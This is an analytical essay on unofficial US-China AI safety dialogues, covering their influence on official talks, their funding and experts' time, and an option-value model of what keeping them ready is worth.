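He gives the earlier example of a 2015 agreement in which the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks with the intent of helping their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge "intent", and the agreement soon failed. "Serious incident" could be just as hard to define.

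Washington may also have expected to learn something. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that the talks would give the United States insight into China's AI advances and weaknesses. The leaders wanted the talks enough to ignore some bitter quarrels. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, yet Bessent met He Lifeng 12 days later. Trump met Xi three days after the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips on 16 November.

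These other explanations do not refute the insurance argument, which requires only that the dialogues have something useful ready when official talks resume, even if they did nothing to bring the talks about. If trade negotiators put AI on the agenda for their own reasons and then used a definition or a contact that a dialogue had supplied, the dialogue would have done its job. But the other explanations account for nearly everything the public can see, so showing that the dialogues helped would take separate evidence.

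### What the former officials expected

Before the Washington summit, Kimmel surveyed seven former officials who had negotiated with China and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety, and compared the two groups' hopes. The former officials, whom he knew professionally, had taken part in official dialogues under Barack Obama, Trump or Biden. He found the other six through contacts and referrals.

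Each person rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility was the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic despite the many ways such talks go wrong, and value was how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some topics from Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of American and Chinese documents and others from news coverage of the planned talks.

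Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but on nearly every topic the former officials were more doubtful that it was possible. They gave only two topics better than even odds: nuclear risk, which the governments had already discussed under Biden, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, safeguards against biological misuse, dangers from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

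Thirteen people are too few to show what American officials in general believe. In a group of six, one enthusiast who rated every topic two points above everyone else would raise the group's average by a third of a point on all 12. Because the same few people rated every topic, the gap's appearance across many topics is weaker evidence than it looks. Kimmel's contacts may also share his outlook. He asked no Chinese officials, and the Americans he asked had left government.

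The survey can still show that some experienced negotiators are much less hopeful than some of the people who want to advise them, but it can't show who is right. Sitting through many failed meetings may have made former officials too pessimistic, and giving years to the work may have made dialogue participants too optimistic. Events by early December had not settled the question. The agreement on human involvement in military decisions is close to nuclear risk, one of the two topics the officials considered feasible, but no message was known to have been sent through the incident channel.

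Kimmel concludes that people in AI safety need to adapt their message to policymakers worn down by years of quarrelsome talks.

### Do the participants and the policymakers ever meet?

Yaqi Li's point about separate professional circles suggests a simpler reason why transfer might fail. If the Americans in the dialogues rarely meet the analysts who brief Congress, those analysts may never see the best work on what China means by a term.

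On the eve of the September summit, Kimmel urged the governments to draw on outside experts and to "get closer to the margins of the Track II AI dialogues". He is a former diplomat who follows this field closely, so his advice, too, suggests that officials were not already doing this. He also suggested asking for public comments before the AI talks, as Washington had done in May for the new US-China Board of Trade.

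Participants in the Brookings dialogue have replied to Li's point, though not to Li directly. In R. David Edelman's account, outsiders do the slow work that officials have no time for, and governments can deny where an idea came from. On this account, the two circles are supposed to be separate, and a successful dialogue would get no public credit. This is a fair description of how Track II works, but we would see the same separation and lack of credit if officials had ignored the dialogues completely.

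Li's picture is too stark in one respect, since Edelman himself worked in government, as did Colin Kahl and many others in these talks. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, joined a discussion with James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan wanted exchanges on practical questions, such as how to build a test environment that a model can't escape from. Lewis, whose position was not far from Sheehan's, thought the two countries were not ready for arms control on AI and preferred standards and guidelines.

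The harder gap to bridge may be between parts of the government. Concordia AI found in 2024 that most participants in these dialogues were foreign-policy and military experts. Their former colleagues are at the Pentagon and the State Department, but the Treasury ran the American side when official talks resumed in 2026. An organiser who had spent seven years building contacts for an AI crisis could reasonably have prepared to reach generals and diplomats, and not expected to need someone who knew the trade negotiators.

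Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China centre, told the October audience that official talks mattered, even if they were modest at first, because they gave Chinese participants a "green light from the top". This suggests the official talks may have helped the unofficial ones in 2026 at least as much as the other way round, because experts in China can speak more freely about a subject once their leaders have endorsed it.

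### What a payout would look like

The unofficial dialogues worked as insurance in 2026 only if officials used something that a dialogue had kept ready, such as a proposal, a definition or a participant's advice. Its use must also have made the official talks start sooner, go better or produce more than they otherwise would have.

| What we would hope to see | What was public by early December 2026 |
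|---|---|
| Officials name a dialogue as a source | Nothing known |
| Dialogue veterans join or brief the delegations | Nothing known, though such briefings are usually private |
| Ideas from the dialogues reach the official agenda | Incident communication and model testing did, but the ideas were also available elsewhere |
| Shared definitions enter official texts | The two governments used different names for the technology itself |
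| Talks move quickly | The first session came about 18 weeks after the announcement, and the rules for the incident channel were still unclear in mid-November |
| The two sides avoid old misunderstandings | Their September statements matched closely, apart from the name |

The last row is the most encouraging. The governments came to Geneva in 2024 expecting different agendas, but in September 2026 they announced the same dialogue and the same channel in almost the same words. People who had spent years explaining each side's concerns to the other may have helped, but ordinary diplomats who had learned from Geneva may have helped too.

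On the public evidence, the dialogues had relevant ideas ready, but nobody has shown that the governments got those ideas from the dialogues. This result is partial at best. It is also early, since historians needed decades and access to Soviet archives to learn what they did about Pugwash's influence.

Funders could ask organisers now for a dated, confidential list of which officials they briefed between May and November 2026, what they sent them and whether anyone replied. An email from a Treasury official asking for the Chinese definition of loss of control would be stronger evidence that the contacts were used than similarities between an expert's article and a minister's speech.

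## What do the dialogues cost in money and attention?

One session of an unofficial dialogue usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, according to Founders Pledge, which has paid for several. This covers hotel and conference rooms for a week, flights, meals and drinks, background papers, and briefings before and after the meeting. Some organisers also pay participants a small fee.

The list leaves out salaries for the people who run a dialogue between sessions. A channel that has to be ready at any time needs these people to keep its contacts current and to keep talking to officials.

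### Why not hold cheaper meetings?

In the Founders Pledge report, Christian Ruhl advises funders against saving money by cutting business-class flights and the bar bill. Some senior people won't come without such comforts, or take them as a sign of respect, and the coffee breaks and dinners can matter more than the official sessions. He argues that cheaper dialogues are not necessarily better value if expensive ones have more influence.

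This is plausible, but Ruhl doesn't compare cheap dialogues with expensive ones. His evidence comes largely from organisers and participants, who may favour the spending because they stay in the hotels. In most years the American Pugwash group operated on roughly $200,000 in 2019 money, about the price of one mid-range session today. By contrast, the second IDAIS meeting was at the Aman Summer Palace, a luxury hotel in Beijing.

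### Who has paid, and how much

The table lists the known grants for AI dialogues and a few related ones. The 2025 Founders Pledge grants appear in its *2025 Impact Report*. The grants to the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs IDAIS, appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), a Good Ventures grant page, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

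| Recipient | Amount | Donor or adviser | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | $100,000 | Founders Pledge | US-China dialogue on AI |
| Carnegie China | $100,000 | Founders Pledge | US-China dialogue, subject not stated |
| INHR and its Chinese partner | €115,000 | Founders Pledge | One session on AI and biology |
| INHR | $200,000 (2025) | Founders Pledge | Dialogues on AI, biosecurity and advanced AI |
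| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 (2025) | Founders Pledge | Planning new US-China dialogues on advanced AI |
| Brookings and the Hoover Institution | $50,000 (2025) | Founders Pledge | Briefing US officials on the Brookings dialogue |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 (2025) | Founders Pledge | AI dialogue between the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Safe AI Forum | $580,000 (2024) | Jaan Tallinn | General support |
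| Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Open Philanthropy | AI policy work |
| Safe AI Forum | $300,000 (2025) and $150,000 (2026) | Packard Foundation | IDAIS |
| Pacific Forum | $200,000, then $250,000 (2025) | Founders Pledge | Nuclear dialogues |

Longview Philanthropy also lists a $50,000 grant to Pacific Forum in 2024 for unofficial US-China dialogues. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology argued that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The institute now has a grant to plan such talks, which gives it a financial interest in the argument, though the argument may still be right.

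The smallest AI grant in the table, at $50,000, may be among the most useful. Brookings and Hoover, a research centre at Stanford University with strong Republican connections, used it for roundtables and briefings for Trump administration officials. The grant paid for transfer to officials, which is the weak point in the insurance argument, and cost half as much as the cheapest session.

The full cost of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is not public. At Ruhl's rates, its first twelve rounds would have cost between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. That is probably too high, because the teams met by video during the pandemic. If five rounds were by video, and each cost a tenth as much as an in-person round, the total falls to between $750,000 and $2.25 million, or roughly $140,000 to $420,000 a year from October 2019 to February 2025.

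The grants to the Safe AI Forum total about $2.2 million, or about $550,000 for each of the four meetings listed on the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) website. That is well above Ruhl's range, but the meetings probably cost less, because IDAIS is the forum's flagship programme and not its only work. The forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Some of its early costs may therefore appear in FAR.AI's accounts.

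### What else the money could buy

In 2024, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gave the Safe AI Forum $580,000 through a grant round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran for him. That was almost three times the $204,000 recommended for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but only about 3% of the round's $19 million.

Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a grant of about $1.65 million in March 2025 to one AI safety research centre in London. That is more than Open Philanthropy's two grants to the Safe AI Forum combined. With $100,000, the least that one dialogue session costs, Founders Pledge supported about 14 pieces of journalism on AI and a year's salary for one journalist.

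These comparisons show what else donors could buy, but not what they would give up to fund a dialogue. In 2025 the Founders Pledge fund for global catastrophic risks received $8.3 million and gave away $1.7 million. It had about $7.5 million left in early December, so it could have paid for another session that autumn without turning down a journalist, though it planned to spend most of the remaining money in the following quarters.

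Funding for AI safety in general has also grown a lot. The *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million through 226 grants in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Its average grant in 2025 was therefore nearly $1.8 million. By the estimate above, the twelve rounds held by the Brookings and Tsinghua teams cost less than two such grants. The known grants for AI dialogues with Chinese participants, excluding the one to Carnegie China, total about $2.8 million over several years, or 0.7% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

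No budget accounts for spying by participants, governments using a meeting for propaganda, or the legal trouble and damaged careers that Founders Pledge and Guest et al. warn about.

### How many days a meeting takes

The participants' time is probably worth more than the hotel rooms. The Brookings and Tsinghua delegations together have nearly 40 members, and the table estimates how many working days a meeting of that size takes. The range for the meeting itself is based on the International Dialogues on AI Safety gatherings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, which lasted two to four days according to the organization's website. The other figures are assumptions.

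| Days per person | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Travel and recovery | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Preparation | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Briefing others afterwards | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total per person | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Total for 40 people | 200 | 320 | 480 |

The middle estimate, 320 days, is about 1.4 years of one person's work. If each day is worth $1,000, the participants' time for one session is worth $320,000, more than the top of Ruhl's range for all other costs. At $2,000 a day, a modest rate for a senior AI scientist, it is worth $640,000. A dialogue that meets twice a year takes nearly three person-years of work annually, not counting the organisers' time.

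Not all of the time spent on dialogues is lost to other work. Ruhl points out that if one side keeps bringing long research reports and the other has nothing to show, embarrassment may push the second side to start its own research. Participants also learn things they can use in their jobs, and some of the scientists would otherwise have spent the week at another conference.

### Whose days?

How much other useful work a dialogue displaces depends heavily on who attends. A retired general may have weeks to spare and no better use for them than talking to foreign counterparts. An AI scientist who spends eight days on a dialogue might otherwise have been testing a new model or advising a government that was about to regulate such models.

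IDAIS relies on people of the second kind. Eleven people signed the statements from all of its first three meetings, and three of them run the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI. The other eight include Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Andrew Yao, who is dean of two institutions in Shanghai and Beijing. Four of the eight hold posts in China.

Organisers can't easily save eminent people's time by inviting their deputies. Founders Pledge quotes a scholar who told researchers at RAND, an American research institute, that Chinese participants never accept a counterpart of lower rank than their own. If they bring a Turing Award winner, the other side has to find someone comparable.

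Inviting eminent people is reasonable if the purpose is to draw governments' attention to a danger. In an emergency, a less famous engineer who understands the systems and answers her phone might be a better contact, provided somebody senior will take her call. To prepare for emergencies, a dialogue could bring its most eminent members together once a year and have their younger colleagues talk every month.

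### The same experts at every table

Organisers have set up many dialogues independently, so nobody decides how much of an expert's year they should take in total. By September 2026 Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, was describing an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. According to Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*, organisers of several of these have invited the same leading Chinese AI experts to discuss similar topics, while missing other important ones. At eight days a meeting, a scientist who accepted four invitations a year would spend 32 days on them, about a seventh of her working time.

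Founders Pledge made this complaint while announcing a grant to fix the problem, and it doesn't name the experts or the missed topics. Participants have said little in public about fatigue. Ryan Hass came about as close as any of them when he remarked that some Brookings-Tsinghua rounds seem to make no progress, but he went on to defend the dialogue. People who are tired of repeating themselves may decline the next invitation rather than complain publicly.

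The dialogues' known participants overlap somewhat. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and also issued a joint statement on AI with John Allen, a former president of Brookings. Concordia AI found in 2024 that few academic scientists or company staff took part in the dialogues, which helps explain why those who do are in demand.

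Some duplication is useful as insurance. If Beijing forbids one group to travel, another may still be able to meet, and an American official can compare what he hears from two Chinese experts. But two dialogues that depend on the same scientist offer much less protection than two with different members, because both lose her if her university tells her to stop talking to foreigners. Organisers who want a second channel should look for people whom the first channel's members don't already know, even if those people are less distinguished.

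### A meeting about the meetings

Founders Pledge paid to establish the Conclave, a forum meant to help coordinate these dialogues. It meets twice a year in Washington at the National Academies, the scientific body that advises the US government. Organisers of unofficial American dialogues with China, Russia and India share what they have recently heard and plan what to do next. The subjects include nuclear and biological dangers as well as AI. Officials and the dialogues' main funders also attend.

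Participants are supposed to follow each dialogue's privacy rules, such as the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The host is the National Academies' committee on international security and arms control, which Founders Pledge chose partly because it can work with both Democratic and Republican administrations.

Having the funders at the forum makes the plan easier to enforce, because a donor paying for two dialogues on the same subject with the same guests can ask one of them to change. The organisers have little reason to give way to a rival on their own. The forum could also improve transfer, because an official who attends would learn who in Washington knows whom in Beijing. Comparing reports from several dialogues should make it easier to notice real alarm in China, or a false message that someone is repeating in all of them.

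The Founders Pledge plan has some gaps. It lists the State Department, the Pentagon, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, and the National Security Council, but not the Treasury, which led the American side when official AI talks resumed in 2026. It also has no place for Chinese organisers, although Chinese experts are the ones with too many invitations.

Chinese participants already assume that Americans brief their government, but they might speak less freely if they knew that the organisers of every dialogue compared notes with the Pentagon twice a year. A forum that meets every six months can't coordinate anything during an emergency unless its members agree beforehand who will call whom.

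### Why it is hard to pay for readiness

Organisers of a dialogue meant for emergencies have little to report in a year without one. Founders Pledge calls INHR's talks one of the most cost-effective ways to shape international discussion of extreme risks from AI and biotechnology, but its annual report describes only what the talks cover and gives no results to support the claim. Organisers who need a result every year have a reason to publish joint statements, even when a private conversation would strengthen the channel more.

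Most donors also commit for much less time than the purpose requires. The Packard Foundation made two 12-month grants for IDAIS, and the second, at $150,000, was half the size of the first. The second grant was for core support, which usually gives the recipient more freedom in spending it, but it would pay for only one fairly cheap session.

Tallinn's grants are similarly unpredictable. His 2025 round, at $34.3 million, was much larger than the one before, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list the Safe AI Forum. The announcement includes most but not all of the recommendations, and the Forum may not have applied. Whatever the reason, an organisation can't plan a seven-year relationship with Chinese scientists by assuming that last year's donor will pay again.

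If a dialogue depends on one donor who has an 85% chance of renewing the grant each year, the chance that the money lasts through seven renewals is only 32%. If two such donors decide independently and either could pay the whole bill, the chance that at least one pays in each of the seven years rises to 85%.

Most of the donors in the table belong to a small circle that worries about extreme risks from AI, so they could all lose interest in dialogues, or find a better use for their money, at the same time. The Safe AI Forum got more than half of its known funding from Open Philanthropy. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the International Dialogues on AI Safety website. This policy protects its reputation but may rule out a large new donor. The *ai safety funder bulletin* forecast that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, would go from giving nothing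 for AI safety in 2025 to giving $250 million in 2026. The Forum would have to decide whether such money counts as coming from a lab.

A wider group of donors would help for political reasons too. Guest and colleagues recommend non-partisan funding, so that neither country sees a dialogue as the other's project. Founders Pledge suggests coalitions of funders, preferably from neutral countries, to reduce the suspicion that a dialogue is an influence operation. Founders Pledge would need partners for this, because Beijing doesn't regard its grants as coming from a neutral country.

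In 2025 Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Carnegie set up a joint fund for reducing nuclear danger because many promising projects were too big for any one of them to fund. It received nearly 500 applications in its first round and gave $5.44 million to 12 projects. A similar fund could keep an AI dialogue going if one donor dropped out, but an organiser it turned down would have fewer other donors to approach.

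Longer grants are the more direct remedy. Ruhl favours funding over several years because trust and practical proposals both take repeated meetings to develop. He does not say how a donor could promise money for years and still hold the organisers to account.

A donor could pay in yearly instalments that depend on whether the channel works, rather than on whether it has produced a statement. Each year the organisers could report how many contacts answered an unannounced call, how many still had access to a senior official, and which officials they had briefed. At $300,000 a year, a ten-year commitment would cost $3 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. The donor could stop paying if the contacts no longer answered, but a year without news would not be a reason to stop.

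## When is the insurance worth its price?

A dialogue at $300,000 a year would cost a large donor little, but it would still be a waste of money if it had no chance of making an emergency less harmful or an opening more productive. A funder therefore needs at least a rough estimate of what readiness is worth in dollars. Since the 1970s, economists have worked on the similar problem of how much people should pay to keep a choice open.

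### Option value, from forests to copper mines

Suppose a government is deciding whether to turn a forest into farmland. It has a good idea of what the crops would earn but not of what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits a few years, scientists may find something valuable there, and if they don't, it can still clear the land. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest like this to explain an idea that Arrow and Fisher introduced in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The idea is that an analyst who only compares the expected values of the farm and the forest leaves out the benefit of deciding later, with better information.

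Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, calculates this benefit for a hypothetical firm. The firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future income at 10% a year. If it builds now, its expected profit is $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86.

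Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later built a general theory of investment on this reasoning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that their option value, in its basic form, is the same as the one he had worked out with Arrow. Both depend on learning something while waiting. If the firm would know no more about widget prices next year than it does today, it would gain nothing by waiting.

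A dialogue is different because somebody has to pay every year to keep the choice open, which makes it more like a copper mine. A closed mine can flood or cave in, and reopening it is expensive, so owners often keep a mine running at a loss while prices are low. Pindyck notes that many copper mines stayed open in the mid-1980s, when prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression. The more it costs to restart, and the more uncertain the future is, the longer it makes sense to put up with losses.

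It is hard to say what restarting a lapsed dialogue costs, but it probably costs much less while the veterans are still available. Santoro and Gromoll's *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) describes a dialogue, funded mostly by the Pentagon, that began in 2004 and in which they both took part. Participants needed three to five years to trust each other enough to talk frankly, and four or five to reach a common understanding of basic terms such as "deterrence", which to the Chinese suggested blackmail. A donor who let such a dialogue lapse and began again with new people would have to pay for all of that a second time. But when unofficial nuclear talks resumed in 2024 after a five-year gap, they needed only a modest grant and Beijing's permission.

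Pindyck also gives a reason to pay for the first few meetings of a dialogue that will probably fail. Suppose the firm has to build its factory this year or never, at a cost of $1,200. Building would lose $100 on average. But if $50 of market research could reveal next year's price, the firm should pay for it, because it would then build only if the price was going to rise and could expect to make $150 after paying for the research. The early sessions of a dialogue can similarly show a funder who turns up and whether they have anything to contribute, and the funder can stop paying after that.

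Option value is what someone gains by making the decision well, so the OECD warns against adding it to the other benefits in an analysis. A funder who has already estimated what a dialogue would be worth in an emergency or an opening would count the same benefit twice by adding a sum for keeping options open.

### A formula for the yearly value

A rough formula for the yearly value of a set of dialogues is:

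value = *p* × (*u* × *d* − *b*) × *H*

- *p* is the chance of an emergency or an opening in a given year.
- *u* is the chance that at least one channel is usable when it comes.
- *d* is how much a usable channel improves the chance of avoiding harm.
- *b* is the improvement people could expect if they had no dialogues and started from nothing at that moment.
- *H* is the size of the harm in dollars.

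Concordia AI had counted twelve dialogues by September 2026. If each holds two sessions a year at $200,000 per session, the middle of Ruhl's range, together they cost $4.8 million a year.

The rest of the example is assumption. There is a 5% chance of an emergency each year and a 40% chance that a channel is usable during it. A usable channel improves the chance of avoiding harm by 2 percentage points, for example by cutting the chance of a disaster from 20% to 18%. The disaster would do $100 billion of harm. For now, suppose also that people who started from nothing would achieve nothing. The value is then:

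0.05 × 0.40 × 0.02 × $100 billion = $40 million a year

This is more than eight times the cost, so the channels could be much less reliable and still be worth the money. Each percentage point of usability is worth $1 million a year, and the dialogues break even at 4.8% usability, when about 19 crises in 20 close every channel.

But the result is the product of four guesses, so errors in them multiply. The true value is only $2.5 million, less than the dialogues cost, if all four guesses are double what they should be, and $640 million if all four are half what they should be.

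The 2-point improvement is probably the weakest of these guesses. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, thinks it is impossible to know whether the nuclear dialogues moved the US and Chinese governments towards official talks or were merely talk shops. He adds that ties between American and Russian experts did not prevent or limit the collapse of relations between their countries. Santoro runs dialogues of this kind, so he had no reason to play down their influence. An improvement of only about a quarter of a point would cover the $4.8 million, but the actual improvement could be zero.

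### Experts' time and what people could improvise

The $4.8 million does not include the participants' time. If each session takes 320 working days, the middle estimate for a meeting of 40 people, and each day is worth $1,000, the 24 sessions use another $7.7 million of experts' time a year. The total is then about $12.5 million, and usability has to reach 12.5% to cover it. At $2,000 a day, the total is about $20.2 million.

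The result could change even more depending on what governments would have without the dialogues. They would still have embassies, and some scientists would know each other from joint papers, as Zhang Yongzhen and Edward Holmes did. Many of the research ties that Yaqi Li described in China Focus would also exist. In an emergency that lasted several days, officials might get some of the same help by asking around.

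The table shows how these changes affect the example, in millions of dollars a year.

| Assumptions | Value | Cost | Value less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 4.8 | 35.2 |
| Experts' time costs $1,000 a day | 40 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Experts' time costs $2,000 a day | 40 | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| $1,000 a day, and improvised contact would do half as well | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| $1,000 a day, and improvised contact would do three-quarters as well | 10 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
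| $1,000 a day, and all four guesses are twice too high | 2.5 | 12.5 | −10 |

With experts' time at $1,000 a day, the dialogues stop being worthwhile once improvised contact would work about 69% as well. Improvised contact is more likely to reach that level in a diplomatic opening than in an emergency, when experts might have only one night to prepare. In 2026, about 18 weeks passed between the presidents' announcement and the first official session on AI. That was long enough to find some experts, hold a workshop and produce a decent briefing, though the experts would not have had years to learn what the other side meant by its terms.

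### The thirteenth dialogue

Funders often have to decide whether to pay for another dialogue, but rarely whether to have twelve or none. The twelve are worth $3.3 million each on average, but a thirteenth would be worth much less, because in most emergencies where it could help, one of the others could too.

Suppose a thirteenth dialogue costs $400,000 a year and raises usability from 40% to 40.5%. That half-point gain is worth $500,000, which is $100,000 more than the dialogue costs. If the dialogue also takes 640 days of experts' time at $1,000 a day, the total cost rises to $1.04 million, about twice what the gain is worth.

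A thirteenth dialogue may add only half a point because the same event can disrupt many dialogues at once. Governments can close many channels with one order, and non-political events can also disrupt them. After the pandemic stopped international travel, NCAFP could not bring its Chinese and American experts together in person until May 2023. If the twelve existing dialogues were independent, each would need only about a 4% chance of being usable to give a 40% chance that at least one was, and a thirteenth would add 2.5 points.

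To allow for this, suppose there is a 57% chance that a crisis shuts every channel at once. If it doesn't, each dialogue has a 20% chance of being usable, independently of the others. Twelve dialogues again give about a 40% chance that at least one is usable, but the early ones account for most of that chance.

| Dialogue | Usability it adds | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.6 points | $8.6 million |
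| 2nd | 6.9 points | $6.9 million |
| 6th | 2.8 points | $2.8 million |
| 10th | 1.2 points | $1.2 million |
| 13th | 0.6 points | $0.6 million |
| 15th | 0.4 points | $0.4 million |

Ruhl lists "How many dialogues are enough?" among his open questions. On these invented numbers, a funder who counted only money would stop after the fourteenth dialogue, and one who also counted experts' time would stop after the tenth. Adding more dialogues could never raise usability above 43%. Founders Pledge has applied similar reasoning to hotlines and thinks new ones would probably add little, because the most important pairs of rivals already have them.

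Organisers who want a backup should look for people who could keep talking during a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. These might be scientists in a third country who know both sides, or security teams at AI companies.

### Tiny chances of enormous harms

If the assumed harm is large enough, the formula can justify almost anything. With a harm of $100 trillion instead of $100 billion, an improvement of 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000, gives the same value of $40 million. Nobody could tell an improvement that small from no improvement or from slight damage. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that handing it over seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying.

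In its work on hotlines, Founders Pledge argues that a line meant to limit or end a nuclear war has a high expected value even if it is very unlikely to succeed, because the worst wars would kill so many people. It is reasonable to take unlikely disasters seriously, and a major war may not be that unlikely. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* puts the chance of one in the next 100 years at about one in three, or roughly 0.4% a year. The argument becomes a problem when the chance that the spending will help is so small that no evidence bears on it.

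The case for the dialogues doesn't have to depend on such numbers. With the other assumptions unchanged, they break even if the harm is $12 billion, or $31 billion if the cost of experts' time is included. It is sensible to leave human extinction out of the calculation at first. If the dialogues are worthwhile only when extinction is included, the donor is relying on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

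A small increase in the chance of disaster can also count against a dialogue. The same Founders Pledge report warns that attempts to reduce the risk of war often have large downside risks. In an AI dialogue, one danger is that experts may teach each other too much. The tests that Sheehan warned about are one example. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives another: interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs that are no safer.

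Suppose leaks of this kind raised the yearly chance of an emergency from 5% to 5.2%, and one emergency in five ended in $100 billion of harm. The leaks would then add $40 million a year in expected harm, which would cancel the value of the dialogues. Organisers can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which technical details not to discuss.

### Insurance that never pays out

Supporters of a dialogue that has never been useful can always say that nobody has needed it yet. RAND reviewed the record of unofficial US-China dialogues and found that rivalry between the two countries was stifling the dialogues' impact. It concluded that a new dialogue focused on long-term coexistence was needed. That may be right, but RAND could presumably have made the same recommendation if the existing dialogues had been more effective.

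Waiting for results would not show whether the dialogues are worth their price. With a 5% yearly chance of an emergency, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one. In the original example, the dialogues would prevent a disaster once every 2,500 years on average, which is too rare to test by observation. Even if they did prevent one next year, historians might well credit someone else.

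Usability is easier to test. Suppose organisers believe their channel has a 40% chance of working at short notice, and somebody makes ten unannounced calls on different days. If the organisers are right and the calls are independent, there is less than a 1% chance that all ten will fail. A real emergency would be harder than a drill, since governments might be telling people not to answer, so a drill can show that a channel is worse than its organisers think but not that it is good enough. Funders should write down in advance which results would make them stop paying, or they will be tempted to explain away failures.

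### Will governments neglect the official channels?

People with insurance sometimes take less care, and governments might put less effort into official channels if they thought unofficial ones were enough. There was some sign of this in the nuclear dialogue. The Americans hoped it would lead to official talks, but after years of American requests, Chinese participants began to say that official talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a successful Track 1.5 dialogue. Beijing also declined an official briefing on the 2010 American nuclear policy review, and Santoro and Gromoll had no doubt that it expected to get the information elsewhere.

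This kind of false reassurance could be expensive. If a good official line were usable in half of emergencies and improved the chance of avoiding harm by 5 percentage points, it would be worth $125 million a year on the same assumptions as before. If the dialogues made governments 32 percentage points less likely to set up that line, the loss would cancel the dialogues' $40 million in value.

However, Beijing had other reasons to refuse official nuclear talks. It did not want to face pressure to reveal more about its forces or to let nuclear weapons become the centrepiece of the relationship. The Americans suspended the unofficial dialogue in 2019, and official talks had still not begun when Santoro wrote three years later. If the unofficial talks had been the main obstacle, suspending them should have helped.

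The two governments agreed to official talks on AI in 2026, while about a dozen unofficial dialogues were running. The risk of false reassurance therefore seems real but modest. Santoro's remedy, which costs nothing, is for organisers to make clear that official talks are the goal.

### More readiness for the same money

If a point of usability is worth $1 million a year, a funder can compare ways of buying one. The thirteenth dialogue adds half a point for $400,000, or $800,000 per point. If a yearly round of surprise drills for the existing twelve dialogues cost $100,000 and added one point, that point would cost an eighth as much.

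Exercises have other benefits. In the nuclear dialogue, tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out a scenario, and small-group sessions were especially good at getting Chinese participants to speak freely. Santoro recalls that the tabletop exercises were also almost the only occasions when participants tried to solve problems.

Longer grants also make better use of the money. At $400,000 a year, the four years it takes participants to start speaking frankly cost $1.6 million. A donor who leaves after two years has paid for the least useful part. Ten years of funding would allow perhaps six years of frank conversation.

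Including Americans from both parties protects that investment at little extra cost. Asia Society notes that much of the leadership of American agencies changes every four years. Trust also takes about four years to build, so a one-party delegation could become useful just as its members lost their access to government.

Some of the money could come from merging dialogues. If two of them invite the same guests to discuss the same subjects, closing one frees $400,000 and 640 days of experts' time a year. The money would pay for four rounds of drills at the price assumed above.

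### When to drop a channel

The end of the nuclear dialogue shows how such dialogues can decline. At first, officers from the force that operates China's land-based missiles stayed away. Later they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Eventually they sat at the table and presented papers, but in May 2019 none of them came. The Chinese side had also failed to host its round in Beijing the previous autumn, and its delegations had become noticeably less senior.

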